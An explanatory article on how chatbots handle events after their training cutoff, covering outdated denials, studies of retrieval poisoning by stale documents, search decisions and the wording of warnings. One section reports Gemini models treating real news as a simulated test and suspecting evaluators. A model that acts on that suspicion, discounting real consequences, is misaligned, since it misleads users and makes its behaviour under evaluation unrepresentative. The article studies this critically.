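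Hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it, according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), a *Columbia Journalism Review* article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. ChatGPT wrote, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, wrote that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". The date in Perplexity's answer was a reason to doubt it, since information from late 2025 can't rule out an event in January 2026.

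Marcus, a critic of language models, notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot got it right. He blames the underlying technology, which is "stuck in the past", and *Wired* also called the errors expected behaviour. The ChatGPT version *Wired* used had a training cutoff of September 2024.

The Tow Center disagrees. When it put the same question to ChatGPT on January 5, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the answers probably differed because ChatGPT searched only the second time. Searching costs money and slows the answer, so the companies automate the decision of when to search, and they don't disclose how it is made. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and devoted fewer resources to it.

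Marcus found ChatGPT's answer corrected within a couple of hours. He suspected that OpenAI had patched it by hand, which is possible, but a search would have produced the same change. When Republic World (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok the same questions about the capture, most answered accurately.

ChatGPT's first answer failed somewhat differently from Gemini's. In Karpathy's exchange, Gemini dismissed articles that were in its context, whereas ChatGPT apparently had only the user's question and its training to draw on.

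Some suspicion was reasonable, since EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that some of the viral pictures came from Google's AI tools, and the US government had released no official ones at the time. A model could have called the photographs fake while still accepting that the capture had happened.

### True news taken for a test

Turning on search doesn't always correct a model's outdated beliefs. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a February 2026 post by a regular user of Gemini 3 Pro, quotes the model's reasoning on several questions about current affairs. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model found 2026 news items that mentioned a second Trump term and treated them as possible "alternate reality or satire". It also treated GPT-5.2 as a fictional model. On another question, it concluded that the search results were "almost certainly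 simulated" and that someone was testing it. It treated the date in the system prompt, February 12, 2026, as further evidence of a test.

Nearly all the final answers were reasonable, so the main problem here was wasted time and computation. But a model that treats the news as hypothetical might also be less careful about its consequences, and users who see only the answer wouldn't know.

Nobody has established the cause. Blair guesses that Google trained the model on so many artificial test scenarios that it came to expect them everywhere. A commenter on the February post suggests a compatible explanation, that training against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in web pages, may have made the model suspicious of strange content.

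It is also unclear how common the problem is now. These reports date from April 2025 to February 2026 and all concern Gemini models. No published test seems to measure how often GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the latest Claude models mistake real events for fiction. One indirect sign of improvement is that GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 did not dismiss the recent dates in Phan and Nguyen's questions about Vietnam's provinces. But these models had already learned of the reform in training, so the questions did not test how they respond to new information.

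### One outdated document

The opposite error is easier to measure, because researchers can choose the document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 pieces of advice or rules that have since been reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In law, for example, US courts were supposed to defer to federal agencies' reading of unclear laws until the Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024.

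Each model first answered the question without a document. If it was correct, it answered again with a document stating the old advice. An answer counted as "poisoned" if the model was right without the document and wrong with it. This excludes questions the model already got wrong, so the document must account for the change.

The "document" was a single line, such as "Retrieved documentation from 2015" followed by the old recommendation. In one version, that was all. In another, the line was labelled "most current", and the prompt told the model to follow it if it conflicted with prior knowledge. The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong in two small models:

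| Subject | Qwen2.5 7B, document only | Qwen2.5 7B, told to follow it | Llama 3.1 8B, document only | Llama 3.1 8B, told to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 36% | 76% | 30% | 66% |
| Law | 44% | 62% | 17% | 20% |
| Software | 29% | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Platform policy | 41% | 54% | 15% | 42% |

The "document only" columns are the better guide to a model's judgement, because a model that gives the old answer when the prompt includes the instruction is doing what the prompt asked. The paper's highest figures, 91% for Llama 3.1 70B and 85% for Qwen2.5 72B on medical questions, come from prompts with the instruction. They could reflect large models following instructions more closely as much as poorer judgement.

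For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, one outdated line overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers and 16 of 79 answers in the other three subjects. The same caution applies to these results, because the paper doesn't say outright which prompt the model received.

When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the old medical advice with the current advice and kept the instruction, six open models answered at least 86 of 87 questions correctly. Documents with the right answer were therefore very useful, but the models followed documents with the wrong answer too readily.

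The models could sometimes identify doubtful documents. When asked to label each piece of medical advice as current, superseded or uncertain, the small Qwen model labelled 86 of 87 up-to-date statements current, but only 10 of 87 outdated ones. It may have relied only on the year given in the prompt. Its answers often did not reflect the doubts it reported. Of the outdated statements it labelled uncertain, 49 concerned questions it could answer correctly without a document, but it got 36 of those questions wrong when instructed to follow the statements.

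### What reduced the damage

Leaving out the instruction to follow the document roughly halved the poisoning in medicine. Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether dates would help, using 50 reversals whose timing was certain. They gave models the same old advice with two different dates for "today", one before the reversal and one after. A model should give the old answer for the earlier date and the new answer for the later one.

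With only the dates in the prompt, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in 6 of 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. With the prompt also specifying when the advice had stopped applying, they switched in 50 and 47 cases. With the same information in a small table, both switched in all 50. The two smaller models improved much less.

The paper concludes that models can't reliably use dates to work out whether evidence still applies. But a guideline from 2015 may still hold in 2026, and a reader who doesn't know whether it has changed can't tell from its date. When the prompt includes the expiry date, the model only has to compare two dates. The paper's analysis of the models' internals fits this, since the parts responsible for the expiry date's effect also helped compare ordinary numbers. The experiment shows that an expiry date is far more useful than a publication date, but it doesn't test how well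 models judge whether evidence still applies when they don't know the expiry date and the document doesn't give it.

The third remedy was to choose better documents. Each search could return one current and two outdated documents, and Ahmed and colleagues ranked them by this score:

$$s = 0.5\,\text{similarity} + 0.5\,\text{recency} + 0.1\,\text{replacement}$$

Similarity measures how closely the document matches the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest, and the last term is 1 if the text mentions that it replaces earlier advice. With accurate dates, this ranking lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points in medicine and law for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o, but poisoning stayed above 50% in all four comparisons. The ranking made almost no difference without dates, and it never selected the current document when the dates were wrong.

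### Evidence that was never true

Retrieved text can also be false from the start. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). In their tests, popular chatbots mostly challenged false stories that foreign states had spread. The AI summaries above search results did so less often, but still most of the time. Outdated advice may be harder to detect than propaganda, because it often comes from a trustworthy source and was once correct.

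In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models would abandon correct verdicts when given false evidence and keep wrong ones when given accurate evidence. They first had each model judge claims as true or false several times without evidence, and counted it as confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict every time. They then supplied evidence that contradicted the model's verdict. GPT-4o had produced the false evidence by changing the names in accurate texts or reversing their meaning.

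They also tested true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that came after every model's cutoff. They kept those that the models wrongly rejected without evidence, then supplied accurate evidence. The table covers confident verdicts by five of the models:

| Model | Kept a correct verdict against false evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict | Accepted news from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% | 47% |
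| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 25% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 31% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash still called true news false in 71% of cases, even when given accurate evidence. This gives some support to users' complaints about related models. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, accepted nearly all the news, but it also abandoned 70% of its correct verdicts when given false evidence.

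Every news claim was true, though, so a model that answers "true" whenever it sees supporting text would score 100% in the last column. The study would have needed false news stories with matching false evidence to detect such a model. The first two columns are also hard to compare. False evidence overturned GPT-4o-mini's verdict more than twice as often as accurate evidence did, possibly because text written to contradict a claim does so more directly than a real article.

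Judging claims accurately from memory did not keep a model from being misled by false evidence. Qwen3-32B judged 88% of the older claims correctly from memory, compared with 64% for DeepSeek-V3, but after seeing false evidence, both were correct on only 45% of all the claims. Size seemed to help within the Llama 3 family, where the 70B model was much better than the smaller versions at accepting accurate evidence while resisting false evidence.

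### What a careful reader would weigh

Suppose a model's training data ended 18 months ago, when Jonas Reuter chaired the port authority, and a search now finds a page naming Marta Lind. A careful reader would ask how often the post changes hands, when someone wrote the page, and how reliable the site is. Bayes' rule combines the answers:

$$\frac{P(\text{replaced} \mid \text{page})}{P(\text{still chair} \mid \text{page})} = \frac{P(\text{replaced})}{P(\text{still chair})} \times \frac{P(\text{page} \mid \text{replaced})}{P(\text{page} \mid \text{still chair})}$$

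The first fraction on the right gives the odds, before seeing the page, that Reuter has left. For a post that changes hands every four years on average, the chance of leaving within 18 months is 31%, so the odds are 0.31/0.69, or about 0.45.

The second fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much the page should change those odds. Suppose the page is on the authority's own website but has no date. There might be an 80% chance that such a page names someone else if Reuter has been replaced, and a 10% chance if Reuter is still chair, since the page could be left over from a predecessor's time. These invented numbers give a ratio of 8, so the new odds are 0.45 × 8 = 3.6, a probability of 3.6/4.6, or 78%. "Lind" is now the better answer, but it is still uncertain.

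The page's date changes the calculation. If the page is from last month, the two chances might be 95% and 1%, which gives a ratio of 95 and a probability of 98%. If the page is from before Reuter's appointment, it was accurate when written, but it would name Lind whether or not Reuter has since left. It is therefore no evidence about who holds the post today. The two chances are equal, the ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 31%.

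The table shows the probability that Reuter has been replaced, for posts that change hands at different rates. For the anonymous post, the two probabilities are 50% and 20%.

| Where Lind's name appears | Likelihood ratio | Changes every 18 months | Every 4 years | Every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official page from last month | 95 | 99% | 98% | 88% |
| Official page without a date | 8 | 93% | 78% | 38% |
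| Anonymous post from last month | 2.5 | 81% | 53% | 16% |
| Official page from before Reuter's time | 1 | 63% | 31% | 7% |

Whether an undated page should convince a reader of who holds a post depends on the post. If the two names are about equally likely to be correct, it is better to search again than to choose between them.

A surprising claim starts from much lower odds than an ordinary one, so it needs more evidence. Suppose the chance of US forces having captured Venezuela's president in a given week was one in 10,000. A news report that is 100 times more likely to appear if the event happened than if it didn't would raise the probability to only about 1%. Three such reports would multiply the odds by a million, raising the probability to 99%, but only if the outlets checked the story separately. If all three copied the same agency report, they would count as roughly one report.

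The model's lack of memory of the event should not count as evidence. A model trained on text up to September 2024 would have no memory of a capture in January 2026 whether it happened or not, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as with the old page. ChatGPT's flat denial treated the missing memory as evidence that the capture had not happened.

Gemini first got the year wrong by misjudging the odds, since a model should expect the present to be later than anything it remembers. Its suspicion of a trick then made the error hard to correct. If a prankster would supply equally convincing fakes, real articles from the user are no evidence of the date, however many there are. Search results helped Karpathy persuade the model because the user doesn't control them. But if a model suspects a test whose designers could also fake the search results, as Gemini 3 did in February, almost no evidence could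 change its mind.

### Why a fixed rule fails

A developer might prefer a simple rule, such as always trusting the document. How well that works depends on the model and the search engine. Without documents, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 87% of Ahmed and colleagues' questions about recent medical reversals correctly, and Qwen2.5 7B answered 61%. If a search returned the current advice 75% of the time and the old advice otherwise, a model that always followed the document would be right 75% of the time. The rule would raise Qwen's accuracy by 14 points and lower Claude's by 12.

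Always trusting memory has the reverse effect, and it gets worse every month after the cutoff. A model that could always pick the correct source when either one was correct would do better than both rules. If the errors of search and memory were independent, Claude would be wrong only when both failed:

$$0.25 \times 0.13 \approx 3\%$$

What a model learned in training and what it finds on the web probably share some errors. Shortly after a guideline changes, most web pages and training text about it still contain the old version.

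Trusting the newest document is a better rule, but it fails when the date is wrong or when a new page repeats old advice. Sun and colleagues tried a rule based on steadiness. The model judges each claim five times from memory and five times with the evidence, and each time the researchers record the probability $p_i$ that it gives to "true". They measure how much the five probabilities disagree:

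$$D = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} H(p_i)$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the average of the five probabilities, and $H$ is the uncertainty in bits, which is 1 at a probability of 50% and 0 at certainty. The rule uses the verdict from memory if its $D$ is clearly lower, and otherwise uses the verdict reached with the evidence.

When the evidence was accurate in half of the cases and false in the rest, this method had an overall accuracy of 57% to 63% across six models, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It was the best or close to the best of the methods compared for five of the models. One weakness is that $D$ is zero whenever all five probabilities are the same, even if they are all 50%, so a completely undecided model counts as perfectly steady. A firmly learned but outdated answer would also look steady, and so would an answer copied each time from the same old page.

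## What helps a model flag the source and age of what it says?

A model may name Jonas Reuter as chair of the port authority without warning that this may be out of date. It may lack today's date, it may have the date but fail to search when it should, or its activations may contain signs of doubt that its answer doesn't express. These failures need different remedies. Supplying the date addresses the first, but it doesn't ensure that the model searches when needed or tells the user where an answer came from. Source-aware training can teach a model to cite a document, but the citation doesn't show whether the document is still right.

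### What developers tell their models

The easiest remedy is to add a few sentences to the system prompt. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the end of June 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff and has a slot for the current date. The model should answer "the way a highly informed individual in Jun 2026 would" when talking to someone from the current date. If a user asks about a current office-holder, the model should give its latest information, note that this may be outdated, and point to web search.

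Anthropic also wants the model to neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't verify. A chatbot that followed this rule would not have flatly denied Maduro's capture. If the model has no real basis for a figure or a name, it should say it doesn't know.

Two of the prompt's rules are hard to follow together. The model should mention its cutoff only when relevant, but also warn the user "wherever its knowledge could be superseded", which could apply to almost any fact about the present. The model has to judge for itself which facts are likely to have changed.

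Anthropic sometimes uses the system prompt to give a model news from after its knowledge cutoff and to identify the source of that news. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) says Anthropic suspended access to two other models on June 12, 2026, to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. Opus 5's reliable knowledge stops at the end of May, before these events, and the prompt states that the model "knows about them only from this notice". The prompt also states that earlier messages that give a different cutoff may be accurate, because users can switch models during a conversation.

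Handwritten notices can cover only a few events, and they need upkeep. In April 2026, the blogger Simon Willison noted that Anthropic had removed a passage from Claude Opus 4.7's prompt that the model's later cutoff had made unnecessary.

Anthropic rules out memory as a source for children's over-the-counter medicines. If a user says the medicine is for a child, the model should find the product's label online. If it can't, it should give no dose and refer the user to the printed label, a pharmacist or a doctor. This rule works even if the model doesn't detect that its knowledge is old.

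According to *System prompts*, Anthropic publishes only a version of its prompts used in some chats with web search turned off. The prompts don't apply to the interface outside developers use to build products, so those developers have to supply the date and any instructions about it. The published prompts don't include figures on how often the models follow them.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists outdated information among the causes of uncertainty and suggests the wording "If my information is up to date". Its rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". OpenAI adds that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

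One of its examples is a question about Paraguay's population. In the approved answer, the model searches the web and gives about 6.97 million as of January 8, 2025. In the rejected one, it says the population is "currently" 6,109,644, according to the 2022 census. The rejected answer names a source and a year, but "currently" presents an old figure as a new one.

### Deciding when to search

A model searches by writing a request to a search tool, and the surrounding software then runs the search. The decision to search is therefore part of the model's output, and both training and prompts can change it.

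To judge how well a model decides when to search, researchers first need to know which searches were necessary. *AdaSearch* (2025) has the model answer each question from memory and treats a search as unnecessary if that answer is correct. This method accounts for what each model knows, but it counts a lucky guess as knowledge. It would also count an outdated answer as correct if the answer key were equally old.

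*Search Wisely* (2025) applies a similar test to every step of a longer task, counting a step as a missed search if the model answered it wrongly without searching. *MetaRAG* (2026) doesn't count an error as a missed search if the model already had the right evidence but misread it.

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) used 400 multiple-choice questions for which it was fairly clear whether a model should search. Half were about widely known facts, and half were about details in news articles from November 17 and 18, 2025, such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and 1% of the questions about widely known facts.

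Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, but it got 38 of those right. On 90 of the other 152, it answered that it didn't have enough information, so it often seemed to detect the gap but still didn't search. The prompt included an instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts the model didn't know, which may have contributed to the low search rate. GPT-5 mini never received that instruction because of a quirk in the test software.

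The wording of the questions also gave models some help. About 58% of the news questions contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent", compared with one of the 200 others. A question like "Who chairs the port authority?" has no such clue. Pathirage and Srijomkwan gave a model one point for searching and answering correctly, and took one away for not searching unless its answer was right for a sound reason. Everything else scored zero. GPT-5 mini and Grok averaged 0.83 to 0.85 on news questions with a clue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without. Searches that found nothing useful would also lower the average, so the drop doesn't measure how often the models failed to search.

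That test didn't focus on facts that had replaced older ones, for which a model may already have a confident answer. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, a paper since updated with tests from August 2026, included 288 questions of this kind, such as who currently runs a company. Another 783 questions were about facts from before the models' cutoffs. The models could search up to twice per question. The table shows the percentage they answered correctly, along with the results of a separate system that used Google Search:

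| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, search allowed | Changed facts, search allowed | Changed facts, Google system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3 | 84.6 | 68.4 | 87.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 | 74.7 | 60.8 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 90.7 | 71.4 | 90.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 86.8 | 66.2 | 88.1 |

A rule such as "search only for events after the cutoff" would work badly here, because without search the models got between a quarter and more than half of the older facts wrong, even though all of them came from before the cutoff. When the models could choose whether to search, they were fairly selective. GPT-5 mini was right on 94.3% of the older facts it chose not to look up, compared with 52.3% of the whole set without search.

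The models often did search when asked about the changed facts. Kale attributes most of their failures to badly worded queries and poor choice of sources, and the Google system's results show that most of the answers were available. Access to search also inflated the models' stated confidence. A model might therefore leave out a warning because it has searched, even if the page it found was years old.

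Instructions about dates can partly help. When Zhou and colleagues told search agents to give the current date priority over dates in the pages the agents found, accuracy rose to only 40.4% on questions that involved both a past event and the present. Phan and Nguyen's results suggest that it is also worth putting the date in the question itself. A drift probe could trigger searches for facts that are likely to have changed, but only in systems whose activations the developer can read.

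### Training a model to rely on evidence

Developers could also prevent a model from learning the facts that go out of date. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in the pretraining text with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each name kept the same placeholder within a document, but not across documents. The model could learn how people write about appointments without learning who held which post. Dates and numbers stayed in the text.

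When someone uses the model, software masks the names in the question and the evidence, then restores them in the answer. Given the port authority's page, the model would receive a statement that one placeholder chairs another, and the software would replace the placeholder in its answer with "Marta Lind". The model would have no memory of Jonas Reuter that could interfere with its answer.

Cohen and colleagues trained matched pairs of models, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, on ordinary and masked versions of the same text. These are the results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens. Natural Questions and LAMA are sets of factual questions:

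| Measure | Ordinary model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA: correct from memory | 27.3% | 2.1% |
| Natural Questions: correct with passages supplied | 35.7% | 44.9% |
| Natural Questions: abstained with passages supplied | 11% | 19% |
| Natural Questions: chose to search | 41% | 56% |
| Natural Questions: unsupported answers when search was optional | 21.5% | 13.2% |

Masking random words instead of names raised accuracy with supplied passages to only 36.9%, so the benefit seems to come from masking names in particular.

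The search results are less impressive than they look, and the size of the gains is uncertain. A model that can answer almost nothing from memory should search for nearly every question, but this one searched for only 56% of them. It still scored 44.9%, the same as when it received passages for every question. Since it would have answered few of the remaining questions correctly, it must have been right on almost 80% of those it searched for, which seems too high. Some figures in the paper's appendix also disagree with its main tables.

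The method also has drawbacks. If a search fails, the model has little stored knowledge to use, even for facts that hardly ever change, such as the capital of France. Developers can't easily convert an existing model either. When Cohen and colleagues continued training an ordinary model on masked text, its accuracy from memory fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. Masking organisations' names could also hide who published a page, which a model needs to know to judge whether the page is reliable. And if an old page named the wrong chair, the model would have nothing in memory to contradict it.

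### Training on invented events

Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, took the opposite approach and added new facts to a model's parameters. They invented 41 plausible events set between 2030 and 2035, including a typhoon in Japan and the 2034 football World Cup. They did not use real news because later models will already have learned it in training. They also avoided deliberately false facts, such as the United Kingdom being in Oceania, because these contradict too much else that a model has learned. Building the fictional future took about 350 hours, much of it spent checking that the details were consistent.

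GPT-4.1 then wrote news reports about the events, and questions that each came with a preferred and a rejected answer. If the new facts answered the question, the rejected answer was outdated, invented or a needless refusal. If the question was about an unknown event or an impossibly specific detail, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane, the preferred answer was to abstain. The main part of the training minimised:

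$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{P_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{P_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $P_0$ is the probability the model assigned before this training, $\beta$ is a fixed scale, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Half of the examples came from a general training set, to protect the model's other abilities.

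The table shows the results after training on 542 facts. The first two columns cover questions about the invented events, and the last two cover 258 unanswerable questions:

| Model | Correct with facts in the prompt | Correct after training | Abstained before training | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 73.7% | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.7% | 64.9% | 77.1% | 65.9% |
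| Gemma 3 4B | 53.7% | 79.1% | 66.7% | 74.8% |

The gains came from questions that required reasoning, especially about an event's consequences. For single facts, putting the information in the prompt worked better, with about 91% accuracy, because the trained models often got exact numbers wrong. Also giving the trained models ten retrieved facts removed that weakness.

OLMo became 11 points less likely to abstain when it should. Learning about some events in a period may make a model too ready to answer questions about other events in that period. All three models also lost 0.7 to 3.6 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

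Generating the text for 542 facts took 18 hours and training took another 8 on two H100 chips, or about three minutes per fact in total. The time per fact was similar for 1,536 facts. Zheng and colleagues updated each model only once, so they don't know whether a second update would erase some of the first.

This training also teaches the model to either give the new answer or abstain, and to avoid the outdated answer altogether. Often the most useful response would be to give the outdated answer with a warning, for example, that Reuter was the last chair the model knows of but this may have changed.

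### What a good warning looks like

Anthropic warns on its help page that models may not have accurate information about events after their cutoffs. This is reasonable on a help page, but the same sentence attached to every answer wouldn't tell a user which answers to check. A better warning depends on the fact and on where the model got it:

| What the model has | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Only its training, for a post that changes often | "Jonas Reuter, as far as I know. The post changes every few years and my information is at least 18 months old, so check the authority's website." |
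| An undated page | "Marta Lind, according to the authority's website, but the page has no date." |
| A recent page that contradicts its training | "Marta Lind, according to a page from last month. I had Jonas Reuter as chair, so this seems to be a recent change." |
| A fact that hardly ever changes | "Paris." |

The first example includes "at least" because the time since the cutoff is the minimum age of what the model learned in training. A fact can be much older, as OLMo 2's answers showed.

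The case against constant hedging starts from the cost of a needless warning. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. A warning therefore does some harm when the answer is right and some good when it is wrong. Let $c$ be that harm, $g$ that good, and $q$ the chance that the answer is wrong. A warning is worthwhile if $qg$ is greater than $(1-q)c$, which means:

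$$q > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

Suppose the good done by a warning on a wrong answer, $g$, is four times the harm done by a needless warning, $c$. The model should then warn whenever the chance of an error is above 20%. Eighteen months after the cutoff, the chance that the port authority has a new chair is 31%, so the model should warn. For a post that changes hands every 20 years, the chance is 7%, so the model should give the name without a warning. If an error could injure someone, $g$ might be 99 times $c$, and the threshold would fall to 1%.

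These ratios are invented, and real ones depend on how people respond to warnings. A warning doesn't help someone who always checks the chair's name before writing a letter, and someone who never checks needs it more but may ignore it.

Models can also hedge constantly instead of finding the answer. In the Paraguay example, adding "this may be out of date" to the census figure would have been more honest than saying "currently", but the user would still have had to look up the population. OpenAI wants its models to use tools to reduce their uncertainty where they can, so they would need warnings only for what they can't resolve by searching.

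Some output formats leave no room for a warning. OpenAI notes that output processed by a program usually has to follow a precise format. If a company's software accepts only the chair's name, "Jonas Reuter" will go into its database without any caveat. The developer could avoid this by adding fields for the source and its date, and allowing the model to enter "unknown".
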